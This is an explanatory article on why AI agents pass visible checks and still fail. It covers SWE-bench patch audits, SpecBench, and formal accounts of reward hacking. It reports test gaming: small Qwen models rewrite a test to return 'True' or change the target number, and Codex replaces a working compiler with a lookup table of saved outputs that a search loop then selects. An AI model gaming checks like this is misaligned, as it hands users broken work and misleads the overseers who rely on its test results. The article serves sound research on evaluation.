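# How code, retrieval and browser agents pass visible checks and still fail

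## What a visible check can and cannot show

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools. It can run programs, search, click and type, and use the results to decide on its next step. People give agents whole tasks and seldom have time to review everything the agent did, so they look for a sign that the work is right. The sign is usually passing tests for a program, footnotes for a written answer, or a message such as "Saved" for a task on a website. An agent can produce any of these signs even when its work is wrong.

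### Three kinds of agent

A coding agent edits a software project's files and runs the result. It normally checks its work with a test suite, a collection of small programs that each feed the software an input and compare the output with the expected one. When a test fails, the agent reads the error, changes the code and runs the suite again. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) explain that developers rely heavily on the suite because agents now write more code than any developer can review, and a clean test report takes the place of reading it.

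A retrieval agent answers questions from documents that it looks up. In older systems, the designer decided in advance when the system would search. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that an agent's model chooses while it works whether to search, what to search for and how often. The answer comes with citations, and the usual check is that they are present and that their links open. Someone has to open and read a source to find out whether it supports the claim, meaning that its text states or entails the claim.

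A browser agent operates websites by reading the page or a picture of it, clicking, and filling in forms. For these agents, the visible check is whatever the screen shows at the end, often together with the agent's completion claim, its statement that the task is finished. Both can differ from the backend state, which is what the website's server has stored; for example, a page can display "Saved" when the server has changed nothing.

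The three kinds of agent overlap, and all of them work on tasks that include a check. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) moved more than 80 benchmarks into a common format and found that they could describe every task by the same four parts: an instruction, an environment, tests and a solution.

### Two senses of "visible"

A check can be "visible" in two senses. In the first, the agent can see the check, perhaps run it, and work towards passing it. A test suite in the project folder is visible in this sense, however thorough it is. In the second, the check inspects only the surface of the result, as when someone glances at the footnotes, even if the agent has no idea that anyone will look.

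A check can be open to the agent without having false passes (results it accepts although they don't do what the user wanted), or have false passes without being open to the agent. For example, an agent can run a proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof, as often as it likes, and any proof the checker accepts is still correct, provided that someone formalised the right statement. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) uses proof checkers as its example of a check without false passes.

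Their own experiment shows the opposite combination. They collected programs from a range of language models for HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises, usually with 200 attempts per exercise from each model. They then ran the programs that passed the standard tests on a much larger hidden set. Each attempt started afresh, so no test result could influence the next one, but this did not widen what the standard tests covered, and wrong programs still passed them. One exercise was to return the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also removed the decimals, and it passed because the standard tests for that exercise contained only whole numbers.

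A held-out check tests the same requirements as the visible one, but the agent does not see it, and someone applies it after the work is finished. Keeping it secret stops the agent from working towards the check. Whoever writes it separately has to make sure that it covers the requirements.

### Necessary, not sufficient

If a sound check fails, something the task requires is broken, but a pass shows only that the parts it covers work. Veit (2026), in *Good Tech, Messy Spec*, calls a passing suite "necessary but insufficient" and gives examples of both points. He built 17 small security repair tasks, each with visible tests for a known bug and hidden tests for rules stated in project documents that the agent could read.

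In one of the 17 tasks, a project-management service let one customer read another customer's projects. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, two Anthropic models from 2025, closed the leak in all eight runs and passed every visible test. The design document also specified which roles could change which fields (only an administrator could change the billing code, for instance), but none of the eight repairs enforced this. In another task, which concerned login tokens, Opus 4 met every hidden requirement in three valid runs, but in two of them it broke the ordinary exchange of tokens, which the visible tests caught. So the hidden tests could not replace the visible ones either. Veit published the work himself and made only a few runs per task. It shows that models can pass visible tests and still miss requirements, but it gives no usable estimate of how often this happens.

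Passing a check is necessary for a correct result only if the check itself is right. Veit gave a junior developer the same access task, and the developer failed the same hidden test as the models, but for a different reason. The developer's code silently ignored a forbidden edit, whereas the test required an error. Veit grants that this was a defensible choice. False rejections, in which a correct result fails a check, are not rare, and Shi and colleagues discarded about a third of the hardest candidate tasks in their collection as broken.

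The usual way to put a number on the difference between two checks is the gap:

gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

in percentage points. If 95% of an agent's programs pass the visible tests and 60% pass the held-out tests, the gap is 35 points. Zhao and colleagues define it this way for SpecBench, where the held-out tests combine features that the visible tests exercise one at a time. They also state the condition on which the number means anything: the held-out tests may not bring in a requirement that the specification lacks. Without that condition the gap would partly measure what nobody had told the agent.

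The gap can still mislead because it is a difference between two totals, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Results that pass only the visible check raise it, and results that pass only the held-out check lower it. In Veit's token task, Opus 4 passed the visible tests in one run of three and the hidden tests in all three, which makes a gap of minus 67 points. The gap also depends on what is counted. On the access task, it is 100 points when counting whole runs, since every run passed the visible tests and none passed all the hidden ones, but 33 points when counting single hidden checks, because each run satisfied two of the three. A gap of zero does not guarantee that a program works, since Zhao and colleagues concede that their held-out suites are finite too and that a program may pass both suites and still fail in use.

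### How a false pass comes about

The simplest cause is an honest mistake that the check doesn't cover. The program that chopped off decimals is one example. Stroebl and colleagues found another in an exercise on sorting number words, where the model's program lost any word that occurred twice. Nothing suggests that the tests shaped either mistake.

The situation is different when the agent fits its work to the check. An agent that can read the tests writes code for the cases it finds there, repairs whatever fails and stops when they all pass. It need not intend to cheat. The resulting program handles less than the full task because the tests covered only part of it. When Zhao and colleagues read their agents' programs, they mostly found this problem, in the form of features that worked alone but broke in combination.

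An exploit is a solution built to satisfy the check without doing the task. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a setting in which exploits can be identified with certainty. The model has to combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. It gets one file for the problem and its answer and a second file with the test, and it can edit both. The untouched test is complete, so a wrong answer can pass only if the model has tampered with something. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, cheated on 96% of the problems after training on worked examples and then by trial and reward. It nearly always rewrote the test to return "True". The smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained only by reward, cheated on 61%. It left the test alone and changed the target to a number it could reach.

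The gap does not show which of these causes produced a false pass. Zhao and colleagues call theirs a "reward hacking gap" and treat any positive value as gaming, but that name is too strong, since their own inspection found few deliberate exploits. To learn why a false pass happened, someone has to read the code or the log of what the agent did. This matters because the remedies differ. More test cases will catch an honest error but won't help against an agent that can overwrite the test file.

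*AI Finds A Way* (2026) makes a related distinction between flaws in the scoring rule, which designers fix by changing what they reward, and loopholes in the environment, which they fix by closing them, but says the boundary is fuzzy. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against combining such mechanisms into a single rate. A single "cheating" rate that counted both the lost duplicate words and the rewritten test would not describe either one.

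### What retrying does to a weak check

Agents usually get more than one attempt, and they can often retry until something passes. If the check sometimes accepts wrong answers, each retry gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. The following example illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose that on a hard task each attempt is right 2% of the time, produces a false pass 10% of the time and fails visibly the other 88%. If the agent can try up to 20 times and stops at the first pass, the chance that it ends with a pass is 1 − 0.88²⁰, or about 92%. Retrying filters out only the visible failures, so wrong passes still outnumber right ones by five to one, as they do on the first attempt. The high pass rate therefore makes the agent look much better at the task than it is.

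On an easy task, an attempt might be right 80% of the time and a false pass 5% of the time. Of the first-attempt passes, 5 in 85 are then wrong, or about 6%. The check is quite informative here, although it is nearly worthless on the hard task. The table shows both tasks and a workload split evenly between them.

| | Ends with a visible pass | Is right | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
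| Easy task, one attempt | 85% | 80% | 6% |
| Easy task, up to 20 attempts | 100% | 94% | 6% |
| Hard task, one attempt | 12% | 2% | 83% |
| Hard task, up to 20 attempts | 92% | 15% | 83% |
| Half and half, one attempt | 48.5% | 41% | 15% |
| Half and half, up to 20 attempts | 96% | 55% | 43% |

On the mixed workload, retrying nearly doubles the visible pass rate and raises the share of right results by 14 points. If the held-out check is perfect, the gap between the visible and held-out pass rates grows from 7.5 points to 41. Retrying doesn't make a pass on any single task less trustworthy, but most of the easy tasks had already passed, so the added passes come largely from the hard ones.

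Stroebl and colleagues observed the same thing in real programs. The share of passes that were false rose with the number of attempts, because the hard exercises were the ones left over. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, they sorted the exercises into an easy group, which the model got right 87% of the time, and a hard group, which it got right 13% of the time. They put the share of wrong programs that passed the tests at a quarter. On those figures, about 4% of the passes on easy exercises are wrong, compared with about 63% on hard ones. If a wrong program that passes does four times as much harm as a right one does good, then it was best for each of the four models in that comparison to stop after five attempts or fewer, even if computing time was free.

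A weak model therefore cannot always match a strong one by making more attempts. If the strong model's single attempt is more likely to be correct than a weak model's solution that passes the tests, no number of retries closes the gap. The models in the experiment are now outdated, but the calculation does not depend on them. It does assume that the model gets no feedback between attempts. An agent that reads the error message before retrying may become more likely to write a correct program, or more likely to write one that passes the tests and does little else right, and the calculation does not show which. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of very large-scale sampling, had already cautioned that unit tests can accept wrong programs and reject correct ones, and that this matters as soon as a model is sampled repeatedly.

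### Why effort moves to what is measured

The discussion so far has treated the check as a filter, but it is often also a target. Goodhart's law, which goes back to a 1975 paper by Charles Goodhart on monetary policy, is commonly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally defined the idea for AI in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true goal leads to poor results by the true goal. A stand-in can be hacked if it ranks some behaviour A above another behaviour B while the true goal ranks B above A. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the score counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, and the owner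 gets one clean room instead of two. If the score counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, even though cleaning the kitchen still earns nothing.

So an incomplete measure is not always dangerous, though it usually is. Skalse and colleagues prove that once every randomised mixture of behaviours is allowed, a reversal exists unless the two scores rank everything alike or one of them is constant. The proof shows what could happen under optimisation, but not whether a given agent will find the reversal. The definition does not mention intent, so it covers work fitted to the check as well as exploits.

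*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adds an account of how an agent allocates effort. It adapts a 1991 economics result by Holmström and Milgrom about people with several duties, only some of which their employer can measure. In the model, the agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities of the work. A quality that the evaluation covers has weight λr + (1 − λ)w, where w is its worth to the user, r is its reward in the evaluation, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation steers the agent instead of the user's goal. A quality that the evaluation leaves out has weight only (1 − λ)w.

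If two qualities are equally valuable, w and r are both 1, λ is one half, and quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent puts 80% of its effort into the measured quality and 20% into the other, although an even split would serve the user best. Adding tools worsens the problem, on this account, because tools can go wrong in pairs. Ten tools make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, and evaluation budgets do not grow that fast.

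The paper is a preprint with proofs and no experiments, and much of its conclusion is already contained in the premise that λ is greater than zero. If the evaluation steers the agent at all and leaves something out, the agent will neglect what is left out to some degree. The degree of neglect is an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a version trained further by reward. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. The comparison covers a single model family, and the survey calls it suggestive.

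Khalifa and colleagues trained eight small models directly on a reward that the models could get by cheating, but six of them got better at the arithmetic instead. The researchers then trained the honest models on solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which were cheats, before applying the same reward. This time Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80 to 90%, while Llama 3.1 8B still did not cheat. The training data contained cheats because the researchers, following common practice, had kept every solution that passed the visible check.

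## Patches that pass SWE-bench's tests and are still wrong

SWE-bench became the standard benchmark for coding agents. Carlos Jimenez and colleagues built it in 2023 from the history of 12 open-source Python projects, including the web framework Django and the algebra package SymPy. Since 2025, four studies have more closely checked patches (sets of code edits) that passed SWE-bench's tests. Their estimates of the share that are wrong range from under a tenth to a fifth.

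### How a task is built and graded

Each SWE-bench task is built from a past change to a software project. Someone reported a bug or asked for a change in a written report called an issue, and a developer answered with a pull request, a set of proposed edits that included tests. SWE-bench gives the agent the issue and a copy of the project from before the fix, and the agent returns a patch. The developer's fix, which the agent is not given, is called the reference patch.

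SWE-bench grades an agent's patch by applying it and running the developers' tests. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail before the patch and must pass after it, as evidence that the patch resolves the issue. The PASS_TO_PASS tests already passed and must still pass, as evidence that the patch broke nothing. A task counts as resolved if all the tests in both groups pass, and an agent's score is the percentage of tasks it resolves.

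SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks, and SWE-bench Lite is a selection of 300 of them. Most of the evidence concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in 2024. For that set, 93 professional developers reviewed tasks to remove those with vague issues or overly specific tests, but OpenAI's later audit found many tests that still rejected correct work. Tests that accept wrong work are harder to spot by reading. Yu, Zhu and colleagues note in *UTBoost* (2025) that even experienced engineers struggle to judge whether a test is comprehensive.

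Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) point out in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* that the agent has no access to the grading tests while it works. These tests are a visible check only for people who read the leaderboard. A wrong patch passes because the tests don't cover the fault, not because the agent fitted its code to them.

Test coverage is likely to be thin for two reasons. The developer wrote the tests to confirm one particular fix and didn't need them to distinguish every correct patch from every incorrect one. SWE-bench also runs only the test files that the pull request changed.

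Researchers in automated program repair had found "plausible but incorrect" patches years earlier. Wang and colleagues cite a 2015 assessment of 84 patches that passed their tests, of which only 11 were correct. The repair programs of that time did have access to the tests, so their failures came from both weak test coverage and overfitting to the tests.

### A repair that stops halfway: django-11276

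*Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) works through a slightly simplified Django task. Django's `escape()` function replaces characters that have a special meaning in web pages with codes, so that a browser displays the characters instead of acting on them. The issue called for a change in the function's output format. Two formats can look the same to a visitor. For example, `&#39;` and `&#x27;` both appear on the page as an apostrophe.

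A program that compares text treats the old and new formats as different, and another part of Django depends on the format of the codes `escape()` produces. The function `urlize()`, which turns web addresses into links, receives text that has gone through `escape()` and converts the codes back before it handles the address. If `escape()` switches to a new format and `urlize()` still expects the old one, the address comes out wrong. The developer therefore changed both functions, but Trae, a coding agent from ByteDance, changed only `escape()`.

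SWE-bench counted Trae's patch as correct. Like the reference patch, it passes the developer's test, which gives `escape()` a text and compares the result with the expected codes. No test also ran the text through `urlize()`, so Li and colleagues added one that sends an address through both functions and checks the final link. Trae's patch fails this test, which the reference patch passes.

This patch is wrong however one interprets the issue, because it breaks a function that used to work. The PASS_TO_PASS tests are meant to catch such regressions, but none of them executes this code path.

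### Running more tests

The easiest improvement is to run each project's whole test suite, which requires no new tests. Wang and colleagues did this for 877 passing patches on SWE-bench Verified from three agents that were among the best when the study appeared in 2025 (CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands). They excluded tests of coding style and tests that gave unstable results. Sixty-eight patches (7.8%) failed a developer's test that the reference patch passed. One of them changed how Django encodes session data in an older format, and the result did not match Django's own decoding function. These rejections are hard to dispute because the projects' own developers wrote the tests.

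UTBoost uses GPT-4o to add tests to SWE-bench. The model takes the issue, the project's code and the existing tests as input, selects a location for a new test and writes it. UTBoost runs the new test on the project with the reference patch and again with an agent's patch. When the results differed, two of the authors read the code and decided whether the difference was due to gaps in the existing tests' coverage.

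Yu and colleagues applied this method to the leaderboards of 15 December 2024, which had 44 agents on Lite and 45 on Verified. They found insufficient tests in 36 tasks, some of which are in both sets. On those tasks, the new tests rejected 170 of 599 previously passing patches in Lite (28%) and 92 of 584 in Verified (16%). The share rejected among all passing patches is much lower. The method needs a passing patch to compare with the reference, so it cannot examine tasks that no agent has passed.

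One of the weak tasks concerned Seaborn, a charting library. The fix was meant to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data, and the developer's test used data with missing values in both x and y. An IBM agent wrote a patch that dropped the missing values from each list separately. When only x had a missing value, the lists ended up with different lengths and the function stopped with an error.

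The paper's count of 345 wrong patches includes some that failed SWE-bench's existing tests but were accepted because the benchmark misread the results. SWE-bench extracts test results from a log by matching text patterns, and when an entry ran over two lines, it could record a comment as the test's name. Correcting this changed the recorded tests for more than half the tasks in both Lite and Verified. It exposed 64 wrong patches in Lite and 79 in Verified. The new tests also rejected many of these.

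### Wrong patches made on purpose

The other two methods deliberately break the reference patch to find gaps in the existing tests, where new tests are most useful. If a broken version still passes, the tests don't check the behavior that was broken.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author as UTBoost, works in two stages. GPT-5 first writes additional tests, then revises them to loosen any that depend on details of the reference patch, such as the wording of an error message. A program analysis finds the lines within the same function or class that affect the changed code or are affected by it. GPT-5 then writes tests for any of those lines that no test has reached.

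In the second stage, the model deliberately writes wrong patches that pass the original tests. One task, from the astronomy package Astropy, required a file reader to accept commands in any mix of upper and lower case. The wrong patch recognised "NO" and "no" as the mark for a missing value, but not "No". A majority of three model judgements determines whether such a patch concerns the issue and behaves differently. If it does and it still passes the improved tests, the model writes another test to catch it.

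The second stage, which used deliberately wrong patches, caught bad patches on more additional tasks than the search for unreached lines did. A test can run a line of code without checking what the line produced. The first batch of tests rejected at least one passing patch on 190 of the 500 tasks. Tests for unreached lines raised that to 198, and the second stage raised it to 251.

Yu and colleagues ran the finished tests on 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on the Verified leaderboard, with entries dated May to December 2025. Of these patches, 2,184 (19.8%) failed. Some of the errors are obvious. An agent built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet fixed how the documentation tool Sphinx prints expressions such as `A[1, 2]`, but its patch turned `A[()]` into `A[]`, which is not valid Python. Another task was to make Django's "Save as new" button require permission to add records instead of permission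 to change them, but the agent's patch required both.

The paper links such "shallow" solutions to training that rewards models for passing tests, though a count of wrong patches cannot confirm that.

Li and colleagues' method, PROBE, makes small changes to the reference patch, partly by 32 mechanical rules (such as swapping "and" for "or" or skipping a loop) and partly by asking GPT-5 mini for plausible wrong versions. In django-11276, every test still passed after a change to the logic of `urlize()`, which showed that no test checked that path. On 385 of the 500 tasks, at least one altered version passed every test. In a sample of 77 of these tasks, the most common problems were that the tests covered too few inputs (43 tasks) or missed a path that the fix also changed (15). In 13 tasks, the tests checked the visible output but not properties such as its type.

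The figure of 385 tasks probably overstates the weakness, because a model had to judge whether each altered version behaved differently. A firmer figure is the 211 tasks for which PROBE produced a test that passed its screening. Each of these tests passes on the reference patch, fails on at least one altered version, and still passes when the reference patch is rewritten without changing its behaviour, for example with new variable names. Li and colleagues ran the tests on patches from the ten highest-ranked agents with public submissions on the January 2026 leaderboard. The tests rejected 329 of about 3,850 patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests, or 8.5%.

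### Different from the reference, or wrong?

All these methods treat the developer's reference patch as the standard, but there is usually more than one way to fix a bug, and a patch that behaves differently may be just as good.

PatchDiff, the main tool of Wang and colleagues, looks for any difference in behavior between two patches. It traces which functions run the changed code, shows a model (GPT-4o mini) both patches, and asks it to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. It then runs each test 20 times on each patch to remove unstable tests. PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 passing patches (29.6%).

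Wang and colleagues then read 77 of the 260, along with the issues and test results. They judged 22 patches wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51. Eleven of the wrong patches resolved the issue but broke something else, and six fixed only part of the problem. In one task, SymPy had a mode in which it wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when there were none. The agent's patch turned off the check in that mode, so SymPy also accepted coordinates that were imaginary.

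The undecided patches differ from the reference patch in behavior that the issue doesn't specify. In a task from the plotting library Matplotlib, saving a figure to a file caused an error. The agent's patch fixed the error, but when the figure was loaded again, it no longer had its canvas, the object it is drawn on. The reference patch preserved the canvas. The only request in the issue was to fix the error, so we can't tell from it whether the project's maintainers would have accepted the agent's patch.

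From this sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of all passing patches are wrong. They apply the sample's rate of 22 wrong patches in 77 to the 260 differing patches, which gives about 74. They then add 23 patches that failed the full developer suite but that PatchDiff had not flagged, for a total of 97 out of 877. The estimate counts every undecided patch as acceptable; if all of those were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. Li and colleagues report the 29.6% of patches that differ as "behaviorally incorrect", although Wang and colleagues declined to treat every differing patch as wrong.

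SWE-ABS inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 tasks in which a test required some peculiarity of the reference patch. For example, one reference patch for pytest, a testing tool, limited a piece of output to 42 characters, and the new test required that limit although the issue never mentioned it. The 19.8% figure comes from the corrected tests. Excluding those 53 tasks lowers the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2%, which is the safer figure.

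Even that figure may include patches that differ from the reference patch without being wrong. One new test gives Django a database password that is a number instead of text. The reference patch converts it to text, but 25 agent patches don't. The issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, was a request for a new way to pass the password to the database program and didn't mention numbers. Whether those 25 patches are wrong depends on whether Django's developers had ever promised that it would accept a numeric password. Two of the researchers read 100 rejected patches and sorted them by type of error (47 had faulty logic and 35 were incomplete), but they had no category for patches that were valid after all.

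Li and colleagues checked whether the rejections were fair. Two of them read 66 rejected patches and found all of them invalid, although they mention one ambiguous rejection elsewhere in the paper. That is a much clearer result than the 51 undecided cases out of 77. Part of the difference must come from PROBE's screening, which rewrites the reference patch without changing its behaviour and discards tests that depend on how the patch is written. But this screening cannot reveal a test that enforces behaviour the issue left open. Li and colleagues rely on a model and their own reading to find such tests, and their reading did not include "cannot tell" as a regular verdict.

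### What happens to scores and rankings

The studies used different patches and standards, so their percentages don't measure quite the same thing. The table gives the figures for SWE-bench Verified.

| Method | Patches from | Passing patches examined | Counted as wrong | Fall in score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developer tests | 3 agents, 2025 | 877 | 7.8% | 3.8 to 5.2 |
| PatchDiff, with reading by hand | The same 3 agents | 877 | About 11% (estimate) | About 6 on average |
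| UTBoost | 45 agents, December 2024 | 584, on weak tasks only | 15.7% | 1.4 for the leader, including the log repair |
| SWE-ABS | 30 agents, December 2025 | 11,041 | 19.8% (15.2% without disputed tasks) | 14.6 on average (11.2) |
| PROBE | 10 agents, January 2026 | About 3,850 | 8.5% | 4.2 to 9.0 |

No single set of added tests finds every wrong patch. Li and colleagues also ran UTBoost on their ten agents' patches, using the same model as for PROBE. UTBoost rejected 129 patches and PROBE rejected 329, but only 14 were rejected by both. If all these rejections are correct, at least 444 of the roughly 3,850 patches (11.5%) are wrong.

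The top agents on the leaderboard have such close scores that small corrections change their order. Amazon's agent led one called devlo by 0.8 points before the UTBoost corrections, and the two tied for first place at 53.6% afterward. Under the SWE-ABS tests, a version of Trae that uses ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Code model dropped from first place to fifth, as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. An agent called live-SWE-agent, running on Gemini 3 Pro, took first place with 65.4%.

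The new order isn't settled, because PROBE tested the same two agents and left Trae ahead, by 72.4% to 71.4%. Both sets of tests show that the published scores were too high, but they rank the two agents differently.

Stronger models lose more points under stricter tests, mainly because they have more passing patches to lose. In the SWE-ABS study's comparison of models using the same simple set of tools, Claude 4.5 Opus fell from 74.4% to 58.0%, so about 22% of its passing patches failed the stricter tests. The much older GPT-4o fell from 23.2% to 16.8%, losing about 28% of its passing patches. Claude's original score was more than three times GPT-4o's, but its share of false passes was only a little smaller.

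Tests for harder tasks also accept wrong patches. Yu and colleagues repeated the SWE-ABS procedure on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark in four programming languages on which the best agent then scored 45.9%. They used 150 tasks that at least one agent had passed. Scores on this sample fell by 16.5 points on average, slightly more than on Verified.

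## SpecBench: features that pass one at a time and fail together

SWE-bench hides its grading tests from the agent, whereas developers usually let a coding agent run the test suite as it works. SpecBench follows the developers' practice by having the agent write a whole program against visible tests. Held-out tests then measure how well the program's features work together.

### The tasks and the two sets of tests

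SpecBench has 30 tasks in systems programming, which covers software such as databases, compilers and emulators. Zhao and colleagues supply a reference program for each task. The shortest is a parser for the JSON data format, with about 1,500 lines, and the longest is an operating system kernel, with about 110,000.

The agent receives a written specification, starter code with empty functions to fill in, and visible tests that each exercise one feature. The specification also requires the finished program to handle combinations of features, so the held-out tests add no requirements. The reference program passes both sets, so the tasks are possible. On average, a task has 59 visible tests and 93 held-out ones.

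Zhao and colleagues ran three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source OpenCode with several other models. They put each agent in a search loop, an outer program that repeatedly prompts the agent and selects which version of the code to continue from. They compared three loops. Linear always continues from the latest version and submits the last one. Autoresearch also follows a single chain, but keeps the version with the best visible score. AIDE builds a tree of versions and branches from the most promising. Most of the roughly 2,000 runs ended with a visible score close to 100%.

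### A database that cannot combine its own commands

SQL is the language programs use to query databases. Its SELECT command chooses what to show, JOIN matches the rows of one table with those of another, GROUP BY collects rows that share a value, and HAVING keeps only the groups that meet a condition. The visible tests check these commands one at a time.

Suppose a company keeps one table of employees, with each person's department, and another of departments, with each department's city. Someone wants to know which cities have more than ten employees. The database has to work through the query in stages:

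1. JOIN attaches the matching department to each employee, so that every row now includes a city.
2. GROUP BY collects the joined rows by city.
3. HAVING counts the rows in each group and drops the groups with ten or fewer.
4. SELECT returns the cities that remain.

Each stage depends on what the previous one produced. JOIN adds a city column to the rows, and GROUP BY needs a record of that column and the table it came from. Later stages also need any alias, or short name, that the query has given a column. A working database keeps all of this in a common record. Zhao and colleagues found that agents often wrote a separate handler for each command and no common record. When the query above reaches the GROUP BY handler, the handler can't find the city because it has no record of the columns that JOIN added. The handler still passes a test of GROUP BY alone, because that test needs only one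 table.

One such program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones, a gap of 65 points. The exact size of the gap means little, because this task has only 15 visible and 11 held-out tests, the fewest in the benchmark, and each held-out test is worth about 9 points. The fault is still serious, since people routinely join, group and filter in a single database query. It is also hard to repair, because no single handler contains the error and a developer would have to rebuild all four around a common record.

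### A compiler that does not compile

A C compiler turns programs written in C into instructions a computer can run. The visible tests for this task are 46 small programs and their expected results. In one run, Codex compiled these programs with GCC, a standard compiler already installed on the machine, and saved what they printed. It then wrote a 2,900-line table that pairs each program's hash, a short code computed from its text, with the saved output. The supposed compiler hashes each program it receives, looks up the saved output and produces instructions that print it. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

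Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search loop, AIDE, selected the table instead because it scored 44 points higher on the visible tests, although this removed everything that worked. Codex wrote the exploit, but AIDE made it the final result. Any procedure that keeps the version with the highest visible score can also select an exploit.

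The compiler task also shows that the gap can rank programs badly. Across the AIDE runs on this task, Zhao and colleagues report a median gap of 55 points and a range from 0 to 99. The runs with a gap of 0 had produced compilers that didn't work at all. A program that fails every test in both sets has a gap of 0, so by this measure those compilers rank above the real compiler, which has a gap of 10.

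### Longer programs and longer searches

Gaps were larger on tasks with longer reference programs. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed. The line rises by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program length (their abstract gives 28), or about 50 points from the JSON parser to the kernel. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

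The fit is loose. Its R² is 0.21, so length accounts for about a fifth of the variation, and the line is a poor guide to any particular task. Length also goes together with other differences between the tasks. Seven of the nine short tasks are in Python, for example, and none of the long ones is. The number of visible tests, on the other hand, hardly changes with length:

| Length of reference program | Average lines | Average visible tests | Lines per visible test |
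|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 5,100 | 53 | 96 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13,800 | 66 | 209 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 45,600 | 54 | 844 |

Each visible test for a long program has to cover almost nine times as much code as a test for a short one. Zhao and colleagues give a similar explanation for the trend, which is that connections between features multiply faster than single-feature tests do. But they measured the trend on programs that grew while the test suites stayed the same size, so a team that adds tests as its program grows might see a smaller increase.

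More search did not close the gap, which stayed above zero at every step when averaged over the middle half of the runs. With Codex and Claude Code, the gap was small at first and grew later in the search. No loop was best for every agent. Codex reached its highest held-out score with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch, whereas OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE. Claude Code had a gap of 43 to 48 points with all three loops.

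An earlier version of the study, which Zhao and colleagues reprint in an appendix, found the same thing in a different kind of work. Agents tried to speed up 43 GPU kernels, small routines that do the heavy arithmetic in machine learning. The visible measure was the speed of the kernel by itself, and the hidden one was the speed of training a whole model that used it. The share of tasks with a faster kernel exceeded the share with faster training by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100.

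In a remedy tested in the same appendix, the agent reviewed its own history for signs that it was exploiting the benchmark. When it did this after every improvement in the visible score, the share of GPU tasks that improved only on the visible measure fell from 78.5% to 59.1%. On a second benchmark, of scheduling and packing problems, the same procedure raised that share from 44.1% to 64.8%.

### What a public test suite missed in Claude's C Compiler

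Zhao and colleagues also ran their compiler tests on Claude's C Compiler, which was not written for SpecBench. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how he had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write it over two weeks for just under $20,000. It can compile the Linux kernel and passes 99% of most compiler test suites, including the GCC torture suite, a public collection of more than 900 C programs. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment because he expected the agents to solve the wrong problem unless the check was nearly perfect.

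On SpecBench, Claude's C Compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. It failed about 50 of the 299 held-out tests. Nearly all of these failures came from a group of 61 tests that contain invalid C, which a compiler should reject. One calls a function with too many arguments, and another uses `break`, the command for leaving a loop, outside any loop. The compiler accepted such programs without reporting an error. The torture suite checks only that valid programs give the right output, so the agents could not have found this fault by running it.

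Zhao and colleagues conclude that even careful development under human supervision produces a gap, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. Carlini writes that the agents worked without active human intervention, whereas the appendix describes continuous supervision. Carlini also gives the compiler's length as 100,000 lines and the appendix gives 186,000, perhaps because Claude kept adding code after Carlini wrote his account. A larger problem is that 150 of the 299 held-out tests come from the torture suite, which the agents had already worked against, so the compiler's pass rate of over 97% on combinations of features in valid programs probably overstates how well it handles them.

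Tests with new programs support that suspicion. Csmith and YARPGen generate random valid C programs. According to a report on the project's page, the compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs, meaning it silently produced programs that behave wrongly. Regehr (2026), whose research group wrote both tools, traced a series of such failures to the compiler's mistakes in basic C, many of them in conversions between signed and unsigned numbers. One miscompiled program only divided a number by three and printed the result.

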